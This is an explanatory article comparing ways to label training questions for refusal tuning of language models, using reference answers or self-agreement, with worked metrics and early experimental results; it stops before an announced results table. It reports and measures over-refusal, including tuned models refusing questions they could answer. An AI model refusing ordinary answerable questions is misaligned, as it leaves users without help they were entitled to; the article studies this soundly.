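# Training language models to refuse: labels from self-agreement compared with labels from reference answers

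## How is a model taught which questions to refuse, with and without reference answers?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fluently answer nearly any question, including questions whose answers they never learned. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations. One way to reduce them is refusal tuning, which is extra training (fine-tuning) that teaches a model to answer some questions and reply "I don't know", or something similar, to the others.

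To train a model to refuse, developers must first decide which of thousands of practice questions it should refuse. One method is to check the model's answers against correct ones, known as reference answers or gold answers. Research datasets include these, but elsewhere somebody has to write them, which Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) point out is often difficult or costly in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. The alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers have the same meaning. This method assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but give different answers when it is guessing, so the value of obtaining reference answers depends on how far that assumption holds.

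Three quantities describe what refusal tuning does to a model. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The hallucination rate is the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly. Over-refusal means refusing questions that the model would have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. After tuning, it answers only 50 and gets 45 right, all of them among the original 60. Coverage has fallen from 100% to 50% and the hallucination rate from 40% to 10%. But the model now refuses 15 of the 60 questions it used to get right, so over-refusal is 25%. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal this way, by comparing the tuned model with the same model before tuning, and calls it over-conservativeness. A model that refused everything would never hallucinate, so a hallucination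 rate means little without coverage. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists more than a dozen measures and concludes that no single one is enough.

### The common recipe

Most of the studies follow the same four steps, though they differ in many details. First, the developers put each training question to the base model, which is the model before refusal tuning. Tjandra and colleagues did this with 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They varied the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. For each question, they collected one standard answer at a low temperature, so that it would be close to the model's most likely answer, and ten more at a higher temperature to see how much the answers varied.

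Next, the developers label every question "answer" or "refuse". The two methods compared here differ only in how the developers choose the label.

The third step is to write the target text, the reply the model should learn to give. For a "refuse" question, this is a stock phrase. Tjandra and colleagues used "I don't know the answer", while Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a longer sentence that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". For an "answer" question, the target is usually an answer the model has already given. One reason to prefer the model's own words is that, in several experiments cited by Wen and colleagues, fine-tuning on material absent from a model's original training made hallucination more likely.

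Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the pairs of question and target text to make each successive word of the target more probable. Many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This saves memory and may also improve how the model refuses. Wen and colleagues report that, in one experiment, fully fine-tuned models refused too much and lost general abilities, and LoRA eased both problems.

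Labels produced this way are specific to one model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a recent version of this method that used 3,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, with each model's own replies or "I don't know" as the targets. After excluding refusals and replies that hit the length limit, OLMo 3 was right on 53% of the remaining questions and Qwen2.5 on 68%. The same question can therefore call for a refusal from one model and an answer from the other. A developer who switches to a new base model can reuse the reference answers, but has to collect the new model's answers and set the labels again.

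### Labels from reference answers

A correctness label marks a question as "answer" or "refuse" by comparing the model's answer with the reference answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest version, in which the base model answers each question once. The question goes into the "answer" set if the model's answer matches the reference, and into the "refuse" set if it doesn't.

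A single answer can be right or wrong by chance, so Yang and colleagues sample several and compute the expected accuracy, which is the share that are correct. They label a question "answer" if its expected accuracy reaches a chosen threshold. Cheng and colleagues also take ten samples, and in their main experiments they count a question as known only if all ten answers are correct. They found that the more questions they labelled "I don't know", the more the tuned model refused. They also found that this kind of supervised fine-tuning made the model refuse some questions it could answer.

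Yang and colleagues tried a variant in which each question's training targets reflect the proportion of sampled answers that are correct, rather than a single decision to answer or refuse. If nine of ten sampled answers are right and one is wrong, the question enters the training set ten times, nine times with a correct answer as the target and once with a refusal.

Correctness labels are estimates too, because checks for whether an answer matches the reference can make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the first few words of the output contained the reference answer. Cheng and colleagues looked for it anywhere in the response, a method that earlier work had found to agree with human judges about 90% of the time on part of TriviaQA. If that figure is a fair guide, simple string matching gets about one judgement in ten wrong. Tjandra and colleagues asked a language model whether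 the answer and the reference meant the same thing.

### Labels from the model's own answers

A reference-free label marks a question as "answer" or "refuse" based on the model's own behaviour, without using a reference answer. Most such labels use self-agreement, which is how closely several sampled answers to the same question match in meaning.

Entropy is one measure of how much a model's answers to the same question vary. It is zero when all the answers are identical and grows as they spread over more alternatives. In a second version of their method, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and computed the entropy from how often each distinct answer occurred. They labeled the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. This method counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers because it compares strings of text. That does limited harm when answers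 are short, but when they are whole sentences, nearly every sample is worded differently, so the entropy is high whether or not the model has learned the fact.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed grouping a model's answers by meaning before computing their entropy, and called the result semantic entropy. In the paper's example, a model asked about the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

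Two answers go into the same group when each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The test has to include the question, because a word like "Paris" is not a claim on its own. Kuhn and colleagues used a separate, smaller language model trained to recognise entailment. They labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand and found that the smaller model was correct for 92.7% of pairs on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions.

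With the groups in hand, the calculation is short. If there are M sampled answers and nᵢ of them fall into group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ (nᵢ / M) × ln(nᵢ / M)

where the sum runs over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The original version used the probabilities that the model had assigned to its answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that plain counts, as in the formula above, work about as well. Counting also makes the method usable with commercial models that return text but no probabilities.

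If nine of ten samples for one question share a meaning and the tenth differs, the two groups contribute −0.9 × ln 0.9 = 0.095 and −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.230, for a total of 0.33. Other splits give the following values.

| How the ten answers split by meaning | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten alike | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
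| All ten different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The developer turns these numbers into labels by setting a threshold and marking every question above it "refuse". With a threshold of 0.5, the model should answer when its ten samples split 9 to 1 and refuse when they split 6 to 4. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25. At 0.25, one differing answer in ten is enough for a "refuse" label, while at 2.25 all ten answers must differ from each other.

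The middle column of the table is also a measure of self-agreement. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) draw twenty samples and compute the share that agree with the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next word. This takes less computation than semantic entropy because it compares each sample with only one answer. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) measure self-agreement for each sampled answer instead of for the question. They count an answer as confident if at least five of the ten samples belong to its group.

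Share and entropy usually rank questions similarly, but they can disagree. If ten samples split evenly between two answers, the largest share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If six agree and the other four all differ, the share rises to 0.6, which suggests more certainty, but the entropy also rises, to 1.23, which suggests less. *SAGE* (2026) compares the two as training targets and finds a weakness in each. The share depends only on the size of the largest group. Semantic entropy can be too low when answers that differ on the point in question are grouped together.

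The grouping can also make the opposite mistake and separate answers that are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The method put them into separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the model had not contradicted itself. Some newer work changes the grouping step. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for instance, replaces entailment with distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. None of these methods requires a reference answer, but the accuracy of their labels depends on how well they group the answers.

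Another signal that needs neither reference answers nor sampling is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) have the model generate one greedy answer to each question and average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). They label the questions with the lowest averages "refuse". This method needs one answer per question, compared with ten or more for semantic entropy.

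Mean token probability is related to self-agreement but is a different measure. The two tend to move together, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will also repeat that answer when sampled. They diverge when the model splits its probability between wordings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a model choosing between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain about its tokens but not about the fact. Ni and colleagues accordingly treat token probability and self-agreement as separate signals, and warn that words irrelevant to the meaning can dominate the probabilities in free-form answers. An experiment with token probability is therefore good evidence about training without reference answers, but only indirect evidence about labels from self-agreement.

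### Where the two labels disagree

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference answer is Canberra, and the semantic entropy threshold is 0.5. The correctness label comes from the model's standard answer. That answer can be right or wrong, and the entropy can be above or below the threshold, so there are four possible cases.

| Case | Ten sampled answers | Standard answer | Correctness label | Reference-free label |
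|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing and right | Canberra 10 | Canberra | Answer | Answer |
| Agreeing and wrong | Sydney 10 | Sydney | Refuse | Answer |
| Scattered and right | Canberra 5, Sydney 3, Melbourne 2 | Canberra | Answer | Refuse |
| Scattered and wrong | Sydney 5, Melbourne 3, Canberra 2 | Sydney | Refuse | Refuse |

The two sets of labels differ only on questions where the model's answers agree but are wrong, or are scattered but still count as right. If two models are trained the same way on the same questions, one on each set of labels, with the same wording for refusals and their own answers as the other targets, any difference between them must come from these two groups of questions or from chance in the training.

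*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample a self-consistent error. Drawing more samples will not expose it. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy is meant for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and not for mistakes that a model has learned from bad data. Refusal tuning can also reinforce a self-consistent error. The target text for an "answer" question is normally the model's own answer, so a reference-free label on this question trains the model to keep saying "Sydney".

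The case where the samples are scattered but the answer is right is harder to judge. Training on the reference-free label teaches the model to refuse a question it answered correctly. But a model that produces "Canberra" in only half its samples might easily have given a different answer, so it is debatable whether training should encourage it to answer.

How often the labels disagree also depends on how strict the correctness label is. Cheng and colleagues require all ten samples to be right. Scattered answers include at least one wrong answer, so this rule always marks them "refuse", and the two labels then agree on the third row of the table. But they disagree about a question with nine samples for Canberra and one for Sydney, which the strict rule marks "refuse" and the entropy threshold marks "answer". Whatever the correctness rule, the labels still disagree when the samples agree on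 a wrong answer.

### Four places where reference answers can enter

A method with reference-free labels usually still needs reference answers. They can be used in sorting the questions, in the target text, in choosing the threshold and in evaluation. A method may sort the questions without them but rely on them for the other three.

| Method | Sorting | Target text | Threshold | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
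| Zhang and colleagues, correctness labels | Yes | Yes | None to set | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, entropy labels | No | Yes | No, half of the questions | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, to pick a correct sample | No, fixed at ten out of ten | Yes |
| Tjandra and colleagues, semantic entropy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asaria and colleagues, token probability | No | No | Indirectly | Yes, beside a judge model |

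The use of reference answers in the target text is easy to overlook. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the target for every question contains the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". They kept this format when they sorted by entropy, so their entropy-sorted model was trained on the correct answer to every question, even those it had never answered correctly. A good result from that model is therefore weak evidence of what a developer without reference answers could achieve by training a model only on its own answers.

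Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good replies and needs no target text, but the reward can still depend on reference answers. An and Xu reward a model when its stated confidence matches the agreement among its sampled answers, which requires no reference answer. They also reward it for matching the reference answer, because otherwise it could earn the first reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

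To choose the threshold, Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate model at each of their nine values and kept the value whose model scored best against reference answers on 500 held-out questions per dataset. Asaria and colleagues adjusted their threshold until coverage roughly equalled that of a model trained on correctness labels. This makes the comparison fair but requires the other model to have been trained already. A developer can avoid both procedures by fixing the proportion of uncertain questions in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did when they put half of the questions in the uncertain set. However, half is arbitrary, and it is probably a poor choice for a model that gets 80% of its questions right.

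Evaluation is the hardest step to do without reference answers. Coverage can be measured by counting refusals, but measuring the hallucination rate and over-refusal requires knowing which answers are right. A developer with no reference answers could copy the sorting method and target texts of Tjandra and colleagues exactly, but would have to guess whether to refuse when just one answer in ten differs or only when all ten differ, and could not check afterwards whether the choice was good.

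## How can two refusal-trained models be compared fairly?

Suppose a base model, A, answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Models B and C are versions of A after refusal tuning, and C refuses twice as often as B.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 21% |
| C | 38 | 2 | 60 | 40% | 5% |

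C has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but it also gives 17 fewer right answers than B. The table doesn't show which of the two is better at choosing what to refuse, because B might do as well as C if it gave only its 40 most confident answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a more extreme pair, in which one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

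If a model's confidence helps predict which of its answers are right, the model can lower its hallucination rate (the share of its answers that are wrong) by refusing more questions, because the answers it drops first are the most likely to be wrong. The rate doesn't count the right answers lost to refusals. Tjandra and colleagues imagine a model that answers 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy and, after tuning, answers only ten, also with 70% accuracy. Its hallucination rate is 30% both times, but its number of right answers falls from 1,750 to seven.

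Some studies divide the wrong answers by all the questions, including the refused ones, and call the result the hallucination rate. C's rate is then 2% instead of 5%. This rate is even easier to lower, because a model can do it by refusing at random. If A refused 60 questions at random, its wrong answers would fall from 40 to about 16, and its rate from 40% to about 16%. The share of its answered questions that were wrong would stay at about 40%.

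Most studies that compare the two kinds of label therefore report a measure that also accounts for refusals. But they don't all report the same measure, and different measures can rank the same models differently.

### Accuracy-engagement distance

Tjandra and colleagues score their models by accuracy-engagement distance (AED), where "engagement" is their word for coverage. If a model gives C right answers and I wrong ones on a test of |D| questions, then

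AED = √( (I² + (|D| − C)²) / (2 × |D|²) )

Each model can be plotted as a point on a chart, with wrong answers on one axis and right answers on the other. AED is the distance from that point to the point for a perfect model, scaled so that 0 is the best score and 1 is the score for answering every question wrongly. For model B, I is 15 and |D| − C is 45, so AED is √(2,250 / 20,000) = 0.34. Model A scores 0.40 and model C scores 0.44.

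B is therefore the best of the three by AED, and A, with 40 wrong answers, beats C, which has two. This happens because AED squares both of its terms. When a model gives few wrong answers, I² is tiny next to the other term, so removing those answers barely changes its AED. If C refused the two questions it got wrong, its AED would fall only from 0.4386 to 0.4384, whereas one more right answer in place of a refusal would bring it down to 0.4316. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right, in place of a refusal, would improve C's AED on average.

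A model that refuses every question has an AED of 0.71. A model that answers every question and gets 70% of them wrong does slightly better, at 0.70. AED thus penalises wrong answers only weakly, so a better AED doesn't by itself show that a model hallucinates less. The improvement may come mostly from correctly answering questions that another model would have refused.

### F1 scores for answering and refusing

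An and Xu divide the test questions into "known" ones, which the base model answered correctly, and "unknown" ones, which it got wrong, and then count how the tuned model responds to each group. The counts below assume that all of B's and C's right answers are to known questions and all their wrong answers are to unknown ones.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 55 | 38 |
| Known, answered wrongly | 0 | 0 |
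| Known, refused | 5 | 22 |
| Unknown, answered wrongly | 15 | 2 |
| Unknown, refused | 25 | 38 |

They compute two F1 scores from these counts, one for answering and one for refusing. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is closer to the lower of the two. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right (55 of 70 for B), and recall is the share of known questions it answers correctly (55 of 60). For refusing, precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions (25 of 30), and recall is the share of unknown questions the model refuses (25 of 40).

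B has an F1 score of 0.85 for answering and 0.71 for refusing, while C has 0.76 for both. The overall measure, F1_rel (for "reliability"), is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.77 for B and 0.76 for C. A scores 0.75 for answering but 0 for refusing, so its F1_rel is 0. A model that refused everything would also get 0, so F1_rel cannot distinguish never refusing from always refusing.

B's narrow lead over C depends on whether the wrong answers are to known or unknown questions. If C's two mistakes were on known questions instead, its F1_rel would rise to 0.78 and pass B's, although C would still give 38 right answers, two wrong ones and 60 refusals. A difference of a point or two in F1_rel is therefore weak evidence that one model is more useful than another.

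The definition of "known" may favour models trained on correctness labels, because both the definition and the labels depend on whether the base model answered correctly. Training on those labels teaches the distinction that F1_rel scores, while training on self-agreement teaches a different one. In the earlier example, the samples for Australia's capital disagree but the standard answer is Canberra. A model that learned to refuse such questions loses points for refusing a known one, even if it would often have answered wrongly. This is an inference from the definitions, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

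An and Xu acknowledge that their scores are suitable only for comparisons where the base model's results are available. Their scheme also does not cover unknown questions that the tuned model answers correctly.

F1_rel is partly meant to replace an older composite, the reliability score, which can reward mistakes. The reliability score multiplies the share of questions without a wrong answer by coverage, multiplies the share answered correctly by the refusal rate, and adds the two. On a test with only unanswerable questions, a model that refuses them all gets 0, while a model that answers half of them wrongly and refuses the rest gets 0.25. F1_rel does not handle this case well either, because the F1 for answering is undefined for the first model and 0 for the second. An and Xu score both models on refusing alone.

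### A price for wrong answers

Stating how bad a wrong answer is makes the comparison more transparent. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, then A scores 60 − 40c, B scores 55 − 15c and C scores 38 − 2c.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 47.5 | 37 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| 3 | −60 | 10 | 32 |

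B beats A when c is above 0.2, and C beats B when c is above about 1.3. A gives 30 more answers than B, 5 right and 25 wrong, so the extra answers raise its score only if 25c is less than 5. B gives 30 more answers than C, 17 right and 13 wrong, so the extra answers raise its score only if 13c is less than 17.

The penalty for a wrong answer also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that with a penalty of c, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Of these three models, B is the best choice when the threshold is between 17% and 57%. Kalai and colleagues stress that the right penalty depends on the use, because inventing what an acronym stands for does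 less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They suggest including the scoring rule in each test question so that a model can adjust how often it refuses.

The idea is older than refusal tuning for chatbots. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) used a similar rule, with an adjustable penalty, for models that answer questions about images. Refusing every question always scores 0 under such a rule, which provides a useful baseline. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), a trained filter decided which of a model's answers to show. On one of the two test sets, the filtered model's average score over thresholds of 65% and 85% was below that baseline. A hallucination rate doesn't allow this comparison because it is undefined for a model that never answers.

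Readers can also apply the penalty rule to studies that did not use it, if those studies report coverage and the hallucination rate h as a share of answered questions. With a penalty of c for each wrong answer, the score per question is coverage × (1 − h − c × h). When c is 1, B scores 0.7 × (1 − 0.214 − 0.214) = 0.40, which matches the 40 points in the table.

AED also implies a penalty for wrong answers. The amount it subtracts for one more wrong answer, divided by the amount it adds for one more right answer, is roughly I / (|D| − C). This ratio is 0.33 for model B and only 0.03 for model C. It can never exceed 1, so AED is a poor guide wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

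### Measures that rank answers by confidence

Average precision, AUROC and AURC require an answer and a confidence score for every question. They measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the threshold a developer later chooses.

Zhang and colleagues use average precision (AP) to evaluate *R-Tuning*, whose main version answers every question and then adds a phrase stating whether it is sure or unsure. They compute confidence from the probability of that phrase and the probability of the answer, then rank the answers from most to least confident. Precision at any point in the ranking is the share of answers up to that point that are right. AP is the mean of the precision at each right answer.

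AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, where risk is the hallucination rate among answered questions and coverage is the share of questions answered. To draw the curve, researchers let the model answer only the question it is most confident about, then the top two, and so on, and plot the risk at each coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that the area amounts to the average risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

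If a model answers four questions and gets three right, its scores depend on where the wrong answer falls in the confidence ranking.

| Place of the wrong answer | AP | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (most confident) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Last (least confident) | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

AUROC depends only on how correct and wrong answers are ranked, so a model with 30% accuracy and one with 90% can have the same AUROC. AP and AURC also depend on accuracy. On a large test, a random ranking gives an AP close to the model's accuracy, so a model's AP can rise because it answers more questions correctly, even if it gets no better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

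AURC gives extra weight to confident mistakes. Moving the wrong answer from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.25, but moving it from third to last lowers it by only 0.08. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weighting excessive. They propose a variant that divides the mistakes by all questions instead of only the answered ones, so each move down one place in the example lowers the score by the same amount. Switching to this variant substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. The weighting matters for reference-free labels because self-consistent errors tend to come near the top of a ranking based on self-agreement, where AURC penalises them most.

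A model can also score well on average across thresholds but fail at the one a developer needs. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that a high AUROC does not ensure that a model can meet a strict limit on wrong answers. When they used entropy measures to rank one 8-billion-parameter model's answers to biomedical questions, the hallucination rate stayed above 15% unless the model refused nearly every question.

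None of these measures depends on which questions the model actually refuses. A model that said "I am unsure" after every answer could have a perfect AP, as long as it gave that phrase slightly less probability after right answers than after wrong ones.

### Comparing models at the same coverage

A developer can trace a risk–coverage curve for a confidence filter outside the model by moving the filter's threshold. A model trained to say "I don't know" has only one coverage and one hallucination rate, so it gives a single point on the chart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods at matched coverage, where the methods answer about the same share of questions, as Asaria and colleagues did.

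In the opening example, a developer could rank B's 70 answers by confidence and keep the top 40. If 39 of those were right, B would have a hallucination rate of 2.5% at C's coverage and would be the better model at that point. C cannot reach B's coverage without more training, because a filter can remove answers but cannot supply those the model refused to give.

Retraining doesn't always make it possible to match two models' coverage either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL, a refusal method based on reinforcement learning, using three rewards for refusing. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

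Even at equal coverage, a lower hallucination rate can have two causes: the model may choose better which questions to refuse, or its answers may have improved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. If the base model's error rate is r₀ and the tuned model's coverage is k, then

hallucination rate = r₀ / k − G_ans − ((1 − k) / k) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number it changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the base model answered incorrectly. For B, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 25/30, so the rate is 0.571 − 0 − 0.429 × 0.833 = 0.21, as before.

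When two models start from the same base and have the same coverage, any difference in their hallucination rates must come from G_ans or G_dis. Labels are meant to change which questions a model refuses, so G_dis tests them more directly. But fine-tuning can also change the answers. TruthRL had a lower average hallucination rate than a semantic-entropy filter on the same base models, but this advantage came from better answers, since the average G_dis was about 84% for TruthRL and 85% for the filter.

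## What did the first side-by-side experiments find?

Two early studies trained models on both kinds of label and compared the results. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2023 as a supplement to their main experiments, and Tjandra and colleagues made it the focus of a paper a year later. Both reported that labels made without reference answers generally did better than correctness labels. The strength of that evidence depends on what else differed between the models they compared.

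### R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U

R-Tuning uses correctness labels, each set from a single answer to the question. R-Tuning-U uses entropy labels, which mark the more uncertain half of the questions "unsure". For R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7.

The first side-by-side experiments trained three open models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. They used two datasets: ParaRel, which asks for single facts, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For ParaRel, the models trained on 5,575 questions from 15 domains and were tested on 5,584 others from the same domains and 13,974 from 16 new ones. For MMLU, 2,448 questions were used for training, 2,439 for the in-domain test and 9,155 for the out-of-domain test. The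 out-of-domain tests were fairly mild, because they changed the topics but kept the same dataset and format.

The score is average precision (AP), which measures how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. The "No sorting" column below covers models trained on the same questions and reference answers without the added "I am sure" or "I am unsure". For these models, confidence is the probability they give to their answer.

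| Test | Base model | No sorting | R-Tuning (correctness) | R-Tuning-U (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 3B | 92.89 | 93.23 | 93.33 |
| | 7B | 93.32 | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| | 13B | 94.00 | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 3B | 68.42 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| | 7B | 78.08 | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| | 13B | 64.12 | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 3B | 24.19 | 24.96 | 24.60 |
| | 7B | 58.16 | 59.05 | 64.69 |
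| | 13B | 51.93 | 68.87 | 66.00 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 3B | 26.08 | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| | 7B | 66.38 | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| | 13B | 67.38 | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning-U scores higher than R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. On MMLU, it scores higher in two of six comparisons, but its average across all six is 0.4 points lower.

The in-domain ParaRel results are of limited use for comparing the two kinds of label, because models trained with no sorting already score between 92.9 and 94.0. Correctness labels add at most 0.4 points to those scores, and entropy labels at most 1.4. The gaps between the two kinds of label are wider out-of-domain, from 1.8 to 3.6 points, but the 7B model trained with no sorting scores higher there than with either. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gaps are due to chance.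 When An and Xu retrained two newer models with these methods, the in-domain order on ParaRel reversed, with correctness labels scoring higher than entropy labels.

The 3B model's MMLU results are of little use for comparing the two methods. Before training, the model answered 21% of in-domain questions and 25% of out-of-domain questions correctly, no better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Each method wins one of the two comparisons, but these wins aren't meaningful because AP stays near 25 with either label.

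The 7B model was right on only 27% of the in-domain questions, so it probably guessed the answers to most of the questions that R-Tuning marked "sure". Sampling ten answers to each question would expose many of those lucky guesses, which might explain why entropy labels lead by 5.6 points in domain, though the lead disappears out of domain. Only the 13B model was well above chance on both tests before training, with 41% and 48%, and for that model correctness labels lead by 2.9 and 4.8 points.

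The two methods also mark different numbers of questions "unsure". R-Tuning marks every question the base model gets wrong. Judging by the base models' accuracy on the in-domain tests, that was probably about 60% of the ParaRel training questions and between 59% and 79% of the MMLU ones. R-Tuning-U always marks 50%. Some of the difference in AP may therefore come from the number of "unsure" labels rather than from which questions received them.

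### Reference answers in both versions

R-Tuning-U sorts the questions without using reference answers, but both versions of R-Tuning train the model on the reference answer to every question. Fine-tuning on these answers alone, with no sorting, raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on the in-domain ParaRel questions from 42% to 67%. R-Tuning-U raised it to 70%. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form, because Zhang and colleagues looked for the reference answer in the first few words of the output.

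R-Tuning-U's higher AP on ParaRel could mean that the model is better at separating questions it can answer from those it can't, or just that it gets more answers right, since AP tends to rise with accuracy. The paper's tables list accuracy over all questions for R-Tuning-U but not for R-Tuning, so the two can't be compared on this.

The comparison also doesn't include any actual refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained models that replace the answer with a phrase such as "It is not known", but only on correctness labels. Their 13B version answered 44% of the in-domain ParaRel questions and got 87% of those right. They trained no matching model on entropy labels, so the study cannot show how those labels affect coverage or the hallucination rate.

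The R-Tuning paper gives some evidence that sorting questions by self-agreement overlaps with sorting them by reference answers. The researchers asked another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, each training question five times and computed the entropy of its answers. On ParaRel, the average entropy was between 0.43 and 0.48 for questions that the base models had answered correctly and between 0.69 and 0.74 for those they had got wrong. So the questions that R-Tuning marks "unsure" tend to produce more scattered answers, even from a different model. On MMLU, the averages for correct and incorrect questions were closer together, at 0.35 and 0.39 for the 3B model and 0.24 and 0.46 for the 13B model.

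Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on self-agreement is worthwhile, since a developer could instead measure it whenever a user asks a question. They sampled ten answers to each test question from the models with no sorting and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. R-Tuning-U had a higher AP in all twelve comparisons, once by 16 points, and it does not need the extra samples at test time.

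The researchers were surprised, since they expected a direct measurement to be more accurate than a learned prediction. They suggest that learning to express uncertainty changes the model's internal states in a way that also helps it answer easy questions. Ties may also contribute, because ten samples allow only ten levels of confidence, while a probability can rank nearly all the questions. The same models with no sorting scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons when questions were ranked by the probability of a single answer than when they were ranked by ten samples.

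### Semantic entropy and longer answers

In a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Tjandra and colleagues removed the reference answers from the target text. They kept the name R-Tuning for the version with correctness labels, but all versions used the base model's own answers and a stock refusal as targets. This makes their experiment a much closer test of the labels themselves.

The first side-by-side experiments used one base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and four sets of questions: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SQuAD. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, which the researchers left out so that the model had to answer from memory. They also trained models on TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions combined.

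They ran the experiments twice, prompting for answers of a few words and then for complete sentences. For each style, they compared correctness labels with three kinds of label based on ten samples. One used the entropy of the exact strings, as in R-Tuning-U. The other two used semantic entropy and differed in which model judged whether answers had the same meaning. One used DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, and the other used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general model almost nine times the size of the model being trained.

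The table gives the average accuracy-engagement distance (AED), which combines wrong answers and missing right answers. The best score is 0. "In-domain" means the validation questions from the training dataset, and "out-of-domain" means questions from the other datasets.

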